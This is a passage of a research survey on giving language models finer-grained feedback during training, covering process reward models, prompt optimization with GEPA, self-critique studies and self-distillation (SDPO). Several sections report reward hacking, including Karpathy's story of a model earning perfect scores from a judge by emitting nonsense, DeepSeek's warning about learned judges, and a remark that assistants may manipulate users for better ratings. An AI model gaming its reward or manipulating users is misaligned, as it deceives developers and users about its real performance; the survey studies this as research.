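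The outcome-trained reward model did well partly because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final results it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. A wrong step in maths usually leads to a wrong answer, so many final results together show which kinds of step are bad, as the averaging argument predicts. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where an assistant may, for example, get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

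For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH set. They mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong answer, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

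The process reward model, built on GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, the set now known as MATH-500. On 234 questions from newer science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, it chose a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

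The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small models on the same solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. The trend may also explain why Uesato's team had found so little difference, since a few step labels and many final-result labels led to similar performance.

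The experiment shows that step labels make a better judge of finished solutions. The team never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the judge's scores, and left that to later research, though people often cite this work as evidence for training on step feedback. Picking one solution out of 1,860 takes only about 11 bits of selection, and the scores had no effect on how the model wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the scores shape the model over thousands of updates, and each update moves it towards whatever the judge overrates.

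### DeepSeek's failed attempt and a fooled judge

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, where a model may wander, backtrack or pursue two ideas at once. Intermediate steps are also hard to check, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

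As in the earlier studies, DeepSeek found that a process reward model was good at ranking finished solutions and could help guide a search. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, its benefits were small relative to the extra computation it required. DeepSeek gives no figures and says its failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

Karpathy illustrated the third problem to Patel with a story about a model judge that scored solutions to maths problems. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The model being trained was producing solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". No such string had appeared in the judge's training data, and the judge happened to give it full marks.

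Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thinks these weaknesses would probably get harder to find after a few rounds, but he isn't sure, because the judge may have a trillion parameters. He guessed that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. The judge in his story scored whole solutions, so learned judges in general have this weakness, though scoring every step gives the model more chances to find it.

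His numbers are too pessimistic for at least some judges. In R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness alongside rule-based rewards in the final 400. It limited the reward model to those steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The safe length of training seems to depend on the judge and on what else the reward includes.

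*VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained directly on process reward scores can exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. Dense grades can give disappointing results even in short runs, as they did in Gernitis's small experiment with per-token grades.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, try to explain another disappointing result, that automatically trained process reward models had improved reinforcement learning by only 1% to 2% over reward models trained on outcomes. They argue that developers were measuring the wrong thing. Some had rewarded steps for being correct, and others had rewarded the chance of success after the step, which scores a poor step highly if success was already likely. By the second measure, a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.85 outscores one that raises it from 0.30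 to 0.50.

They reward the change instead, but measure it with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution. The credit for a step is

credit = Q + α (P_after − P_before)

Q is the chance that the model being trained will succeed after the step, P_before and P_after are the prover's chances of success before and after the step, and α sets the weight of the second part. The second part adds nothing for a step that leaves the prover's chance unchanged, so it doesn't reward padding a solution with harmless remarks.

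Using the model as its own prover doesn't help, because a policy gradient already credits each step, on average, with its effect on the model's own chance of success. Adding that effect again leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. With a different prover, a promising step can earn a reward even if the model can't yet follow it up. Such rewards matter most on hard problems, where the model almost never succeeds and so learns almost nothing from final results.

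The prover must not be too strong either, because a model that can succeed from anywhere can't tell a good step from a bad one. Suppose the model succeeds in 10% of attempts after a good step and 2% after a poor one. A simple prover is the same model with K attempts and a check that picks out a success:

| Attempts allowed (K) | Success after good step | Success after poor step | Difference in points |
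|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 |
| 16 | 81.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| 256 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

Setlur and colleagues found that these provers worked best with K above 1 but not too large, and that even a prover weaker than the model being trained could help.

Running the prover at every step would be slow, so the researchers trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress. In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, choosing steps with this verifier during a search was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome-trained reward model, and used between a fifth and two thirds of the computation. In reinforcement learning, the progress rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and needed a sixth to a fifth as many samples. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the starting model had missed even after very many attempts.

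This is much stronger evidence for training on step scores than the earlier studies provide. But using fewer samples doesn't necessarily mean using less computation, because training the verifier also requires running the prover's continuations. The verifier is also learned, so over a long run the policy could learn to exploit its errors. The reward still includes the final result, which limits the damage, because nonsense that the verifier scores highly still fails the final check.

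*VinePPO* (2024) keeps PPO but replaces the critic with fresh continuations from points within each solution, which it uses to estimate the value of those points. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's estimates were biased, while those from continuations were not. Prolonged training poses no special danger, because the model can exploit only the answer check, since no learned judge scores the steps, and the estimates stay current as the model changes.

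By the argument above, it doesn't change what the model learns on average, but it reduces the noise. Whether that justifies the extra computation depends on how else the computation could be used. Eight continuations from each of ten points take about as much computation as 40 full solutions, so a fair comparison would be with GRPO given 40 more attempts on each question. The continuations take much more computation when the reasoning is long, as it was in Li, Yan and colleagues' test of critics.

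An approach that takes less computation is to train only on the few tokens where the model was most uncertain, which often mark a real choice between methods. In the earlier example with 3,000 highly predictable filler tokens, leaving out the filler would cut the noise from about three times the useful change to about a quarter of it. This approach needs no extra attempts, so it has an advantage at equal computation if it works at all. But identifying the right choice still requires averaging many results. Training this way also skips places where the model is confidently wrong, even when an attempt contains a rare and better alternative, so bad habits could persist over a long run.

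### Checking the checker

DeepSeek returned to learned judges for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for faults in a proof. A verifier can report faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek added a second check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults are real.

The model that writes the proofs also learns to check them and fix the problems it finds before submitting them. As it improves, its proofs become harder to judge. DeepSeek then uses more computation for verification to label the difficult proofs automatically, and trains the verifier on those labels. Training alternates between the proof-writing model and the verifier.

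This is a more careful form of the retraining that Karpathy doubted. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics, which suggests that a learned judge can stay useful through several rounds if it keeps improving. The method's gain at equal computation is harder to judge, because checking takes a lot of extra computation and training on final answers isn't a real alternative for a theorem whose conclusion is already in the question. In a longer run, both models could come to miss the same errors, because the verifier's new labels come from automatic checking and not from people.

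### Scoring an agent's turns

Intermediate feedback could help agents the most, because they may take hundreds of actions before receiving a single result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, calls process feedback and credit assignment the field's central technical problem. Most of the new methods it covers are attempts to score steps without human labels.

When an agent changes something outside itself, a program can measure its progress. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states during training, not only at the end, and bases the credit for each turn on how the results change. Suppose a program must pass ten tests. A turn that raises the number passed from four to seven could earn +0.3, and a later turn that breaks two of them could earn −0.2. These scores provide information that a single score at the end would leave out, and they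 don't rely on a judge's estimate. But the tests must reflect partial progress. Restructuring a module may break every test until the work is finished, so useful turns could lose credit.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also favors fixed checks over a learned step judge, which would bring back the weaknesses that automatic checks removed from the scoring of final results. It derives these checks from each operation's declared inputs and outputs. They need no step labels, but they can't show whether a well-formed action was a good choice.

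Other methods redistribute the final result across individual steps. *AttnSR* (2026) finds the steps that most influenced the final response by tracing back through the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the earlier text affects what the model writes next. It rewards those steps if the episode did better than a running average and penalizes them if it did worse. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, AttnSR beat the comparison method at every checkpoint and needed 29.9% fewer interactions with the simulation.

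Attention doesn't show whether a step was right, so the gain must come from a better guess about which steps deserve credit. A step can also influence the final response by misleading the model, and if the episode succeeds anyway, training will reinforce that step. The lead at every checkpoint suggests that the benefit wasn't confined to the start of training. The method needs no extra attempts or separate reward model, which also helps it in a comparison at equal compute.

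*TRACE* (2026) rewards individual tool calls in long searches for information, without step labels, a strong judge or a trained process reward model. With these rewards, the model began improving earlier and converged faster. Faster convergence saves computation, but it doesn't show that a longer run rewarded only for final results would have ended at a lower level.

Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide the credit. *HISR* (2026) argues that a reward for every turn can be too fine, and scores each sub-goal instead. For example, opening, reading and closing a file may be useful only together. The best design may also depend on the size of the model. *The Horizon Gap* describes a study in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages and from extra exploration, while larger models converged faster with simpler dense rewards. A step reward that helps a small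 research model may therefore need to be redesigned for a larger commercial one.

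## Trials of models that critique their own attempts in writing

Language models can also write critiques of their own attempts, which is the form of feedback nearest to the review that Karpathy describes.

Developers use critiques in several ways. A model may revise an answer after a failed test or a user's comment shows what is wrong with it. It may revise using only its own judgement, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. It may also write down a lesson from one task and read it before the next. Evidence that one of these uses works is only weak evidence that the others do. For example, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that a gain from outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

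### Revising an answer

Two systems from 2023 made written self-critique popular. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model writes a reflection on the feedback from a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. Both teams reported large gains.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined where such gains came from. In Reflexion, and in similar work by Kim and colleagues, the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never had a chance to spoil an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of review, with and without this help:

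| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping when right | Reviewed twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Some of the gain in the middle column does not require reflection. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not tried, two more tries would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

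Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a writing task, but its critique prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Simple arithmetic explains why review can hurt a good model. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

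change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

GPT-4 answered 95.5% of GSM8K problems correctly, which is about 21 right answers for every wrong one. Review therefore raises its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about 21 times the share of right answers it makes wrong. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

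### How reasoning models do on the same test

Models that reason at length do somewhat better. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including maths, law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise their answers up to four times, either with no feedback or with a list of the items they had missed.

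| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The checklist feedback reveals much of the expected answer, because most of the checklists come from reference answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the complete checklist while reviewing its own work, it reached 75.8%. Much of its difficulty was therefore in guessing the grading criteria rather than in noticing mistakes. On AIME 2024, where the goal is clear, Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers by reviewing them.

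*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on engineering decisions. In each problem, the model had to choose which of four designs would run a language model service fastest, given files from a simulator with a deliberate flaw. On half of the problems, the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design. After choosing, the model had to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered, without being told whether it had been right.

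Over 2,262 attempts, the models corrected 179 wrong choices on review and made 50 right ones wrong, and 12 of the 13 models ended with more right answers than they started with. GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 choices and made one wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, for a net gain of only two.

These gains don't all come from reflection, since the review prompt hinted at a flaw and the models could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code during its first turn in only 4% of conversations, but had read it by the end in 80%. GPT-6 Astra had nearly always read it before its first answer, so its gain is better evidence of reconsideration. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt, and they warn that their results don't measure self-correction in general.

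Other tests of reasoning models found small or mixed effects. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that revision helped smaller reasoning models on some tasks and hurt them on others. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains and suggests that these models already do most of their checking before they answer. If so, the remaining errors are the ones that this checking missed, which would also fit a result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), where weaker models fixed a larger share of their own errors than a stronger one did.

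Some apparent corrections have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in small and medium-sized models, almost all of the variation in the measured effect came from whether the grading program could read the answer's format.

### GEPA, which revises the instructions

A critique can also improve the instructions that a model follows on every later task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that does this without changing any weights. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a simple prompt and repeats a cycle:

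1. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of training tasks and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.
2. An evaluator returns a score for each attempt, along with any text it produced on the way to the score, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
3. A language model reads all of this, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites the prompt.
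4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.
5. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that hold the best score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks.

The last step keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a problem the others can't. Across four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt so far raised it by 6.1.

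One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. The prompt for its second search was originally a one-line instruction to produce a query. GEPA's final prompt adds that the first document often covers only part of the question and that the query should target the missing part. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A pass-or-fail reward could only have made successful queries more probable.

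Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 episodes per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
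| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average, with about a sixth as many episodes. The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 episodes. Most of GEPA's episodes only tested candidate prompts. It learned from between 79 and 737 episodes before reaching its best prompt.

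Almost all of GEPA's lead comes from the two document-search tasks. Its average lead on the other four is 0.7 points, and on AIME it scored 6 points lower than GRPO. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 episodes, so the comparison may also reflect a poor GRPO run. GRPO trained a LoRA in the main comparison, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when GRPO trained all the weights.

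GEPA and GRPO differ in what feedback they use, what they change and how they search, so the experiment does not cleanly test whether models learn more from richer feedback. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about such comparisons in general. It also describes a study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO did better on some tasks.

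Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, separate some of these differences. They used GRPO to train a small Gemini model to write prompts for a larger model whose weights stayed fixed. On a logic task called Web of Lies, the larger model scored 90% with the trained model's prompts, 68% with GEPA's and 53% with the starting prompt. That training run used only scores, not written critiques. On other tasks, adding critiques made learning up to 2.4 times as fast but raised the final score only modestly. The test sets were small, with fewer than 50 examples for Web of Lies, but the result suggests that critiques mainly reduce the number of episodes needed.

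In later tests, GEPA's benefit depended on whether there was something to fix. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), it raised accuracy by 14.4 points by removing a faulty rounding rule that the experimenters had planted in the agent's instructions. With clean instructions, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), it found nothing to improve on competition maths problems that the model already solved nearly every time.

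In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an independent run of GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's MATH-500 score from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer in a specified format, which turned near misses into exact matches. GEPA thus works best when the instructions lack something that can be added in a sentence or two.

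The method also needs a reasonable number of model calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 runs with 250 calls returned the starting prompt unchanged, compared with only 5% of runs with 1,000 calls. Some calls are avoidable. Variants in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) used a third fewer full validations and still performed better in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

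### Lessons that accumulate

GEPA tunes a prompt before it is put to use. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes an agent that tries to keep learning during use. After each task, the agent judges whether it succeeded and writes short notes on strategy. Before a new task, it adds the notes that seem relevant to its context. On simulated online shopping tasks, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with notes from successes only, and 49.7% with notes from failures as well. Adding failures hardly helped one older memory system and slightly hurt another.

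In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents learn from failure by giving each model a series of tasks it had already failed three times and letting it learn only from further failures, with no scores or correct answers. Besides ReasoningBank, they tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves validation results, and Evo-Harness, which sorts lessons into general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

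All three systems helped agents solve some of the tasks they had failed, but performance on new tasks rose little and sometimes fell. The pattern was the same in a run of 800 household tasks in ALFWorld.

Zhao and colleagues read the lessons and found that even GPT-5.6 Sol had misidentified the cause of failure in 25% to 39% of its updates, depending on the task. Other lessons left out the conditions under which they applied, as when "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". A wrong lesson takes effect as soon as it is written, whereas one misleading failure has little effect on a policy gradient.

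When agents were given only lessons that people had checked, with the wrong ones removed, they fixed more of their old failures. But in four of five set-ups they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons, because the correct lessons were too specific to the tasks that produced them.

Telling the agents their scores, or letting them investigate a failure, helped a little. Learning from successes helped much more, perhaps because a success shows a whole procedure that works, while after a failure the agent still has to guess the right one. But the successes came from tasks that the model could already solve every time, so the tasks differed as well as the outcomes. Agents in ordinary use both succeed and fail, and ReasoningBank's results suggest that failures are useful alongside successes.

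GEPA has a similar weakness when it keeps learning. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded the prompt for an agent working in a computer terminal from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks, and to 195 after a second. Much of the added text was lessons about individual tasks, and the lessons from the first set made the agent worse at other tasks.

### Reflection that outcome rewards teach

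Outcome rewards can teach a model to reflect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to check its work more often when trained with them. A reward that carries at most one bit per episode can therefore teach a habit that lets the model find many errors by itself.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines a "blind spot" in which a model corrects an error in a user's text but not the same error in its own. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

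Models seem able to correct their own errors before they learn to do so regularly. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, nearly the same as the 91% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The chat models in this experiment had already been trained further after pretraining, so their results can't show what pretraining alone provides. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero's base model sometimes stopped to reconsider before any reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards probably made this existing behaviour more frequent and better timed, as they do with other strategies.

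An ordinary outcome reward gives a model the same credit for correcting a wrong answer as for getting it right first time. Suppose a model answers twice, is right 60% of the time on the first try, and is rewarded only for the second answer. It can raise its second-answer accuracy to 80% by correcting half of its errors, or by improving its first answer to 80% and repeating it. Some developers therefore train correction directly. SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its answer over several turns. S²R, by Ma and colleagues, rewards both the result and the individual steps of checking and correcting.

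This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce reflection, but it only partly answers Karpathy, who wants a model's review of its attempt to change what it knows afterwards. A model that notices a mistake and backtracks uses what it noticed to finish the current problem, and the next episode starts without any record of what happened.

### Limits of a written lesson

A written lesson lasts beyond the episode only as text. The model's weights don't change, so without the note the model makes the same mistake again. The note also takes up context and computation every time the model reads it. An agent that wrote ten lines of lessons a day would have 36,500 lines after ten years, and it would have to find the few that mattered, often before it knew what the problem was.

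Instructions also help only as far as the model can follow them. A written instruction can get a model to search for the wider region, but it can't easily give the model the fluency that comes from practice. GRPO's better result on AIME 2025 is consistent with this, though 30 problems are too few to establish it.

Unlike lessons stored in weights, lessons written as text can be read by a person, deleted if they are bad, and used by another model if they are good. The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Some developers combine revising prompts with training weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates GEPA's revisions with reinforcement learning on the weights, and *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA's prompts during training on problems that the model finds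 hard. In that work, the prompts with the best scores were not always the most useful for training, apparently because the model also had to be able to learn the behaviour they produced.

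## Distilling feedback and reflection into the weights

Developers can make the effect of a written lesson last by training the model to behave without the lesson as it does after reading it. For example, a model predicts next tokens better after reading an error message, so its probabilities with the message can serve as a training target for its probabilities without it. Of the methods researchers have tested, this comes closest to Karpathy's proposal that a model should review what happened and distil the result back into its weights.

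### From stored prompts to stronger teachers

The idea began as a way to save the space that long instructions take up in a model's context. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a remedy called context distillation, which trains the model with the loss

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the instructions, X is the text that follows them, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Context distillation makes the model act as though it had read the instructions, whereas training on the instructions themselves would make it more likely to write similar ones.

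*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) applies the method to skills. In one experiment, a model followed a prompt to solve addition problems step by step, then learned to give the answers directly from a simpler prompt. In another, a model learned from eight examples to turn questions into database queries. Distilling the examples worked 9% better than training on them in the ordinary way, and performance kept improving as the researchers distilled more examples than the context could hold.

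In these early versions, the student usually learned from text the teacher had written. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it must continue from a position it has never trained on, and further mistakes follow. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher mark it.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, applies this with a separate, stronger teacher. The teacher reads the student's attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The advantage of a token is then

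log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

which is negative when the teacher considers the token less likely than the student did. In one example, the question was about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

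On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning. In the Qwen3 Technical Report, reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that reaching 70% by imitating more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether generating those solutions is counted, and that reinforcement learning would have taken about as much as further imitation.

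These comparisons leave out the computation used to create the teacher. A more informative experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Since both runs started from the same model and reached the same score, most of the computation in reinforcement learning must have gone into finding the better behaviour rather than storing it. Distillation came close to the teacher's score even when the student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. This suggests the teacher had learned a general way of working that was reflected in how it graded attempts at any one problem.

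This is strong evidence that feedback on every token speeds up learning, and developers have acted on it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with more than ten specialised teachers. But the method can only pass on abilities that some teacher already has, and a model that is already the best in its field has no stronger teacher to learn from.

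### SDPO: the model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the stronger teacher with the same model after it has read feedback. They call this version of the model the self-teacher, and their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Each training step works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question.
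2. A program checks each attempt and returns any text it has produced, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it.
3. For each failed attempt, the algorithm writes a new prompt. It contains the question and a successful attempt from the same group, if there is one, or otherwise the program's output. For a successful attempt, the prompt contains that attempt as the correct solution.
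4. The model processes the original attempt again after this prompt and computes new probabilities for its tokens. It does not write a new answer.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the extra text move towards those with it.

The loss for an attempt y at question x with feedback f is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

The algorithm holds the second set of probabilities fixed during the update. Otherwise the self-teacher could also move towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback. The advantage of a token is

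Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

Suppose the model gave a token in a failed attempt a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. The token's advantage is the natural log of 0.1/0.6, or about −1.8. A token with a probability of 0.9 both times has an advantage of zero. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage, which was −0.25 in the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts.

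SDPO also computes advantages for tokens that the model could have written but did not. When one token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the lost 0.5 is redistributed among other tokens. If an alternative rises from 0.2 to 0.7, its advantage is about +1.3, and training makes it more likely. The update therefore contains a suggested correction as well as a penalty, which makes it instructive feedback in Sutton and Barto's sense. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues computed separate advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest together.

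In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote a range that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range, although the feedback contained no corrected code.

Rescoring an attempt takes much less time than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. The main practical difficulty is that the teacher changes along with the student. When the teacher used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the teacher used a slowly moving average of the student's weights, and 48.8% when the teacher was frozen at the start, so most of the benefit does not require a teacher that improves.

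### How SDPO compares with GRPO

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. Training with an improved version of GRPO raised its score to 41.2%, while training with SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

These scores come from the same 131 problems used in training, so they do not measure performance on new problems. The public tests used for feedback in training were also a random half of the private tests used for scoring. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is still fair, since both trained under these conditions. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5%, is less fair because Claude had no such training.

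Hübotter and colleagues held back test questions in their experiments on science and tool use. The checker returned only a score, so the extra text given to the self-teacher was always one of the model's own successful attempts. The best accuracy within five hours of training averaged 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
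| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3. Without Olmo3's chemistry result, SDPO's average lead falls to about one point. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated a calculation four times and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Short answers are an advantage on questions like these, but not on problems that need long reasoning.

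SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it was slight on the smaller models and clear on the larger ones. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This pattern makes sense if SDPO depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt, which tends to improve with size. The trend is encouraging for commercial models, but none of these studies tested self-teaching on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) also trains the self-teacher to make better use of feedback. It reports gains over SDPO in science and programming, though ordinary outcome rewards remained better for difficult maths.

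Another experiment separates two of Karpathy's complaints, that a result contains too little information and that training spreads it evenly over the attempt. The researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO on the programming problems, so the feedback helped even without better credit assignment. Giving each token its own advantage helped further, and also including tokens that the model had not written worked best.

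### Learning from failure before any success

SDPO differs most from GRPO on problems that the model has never solved, because SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed attempts.

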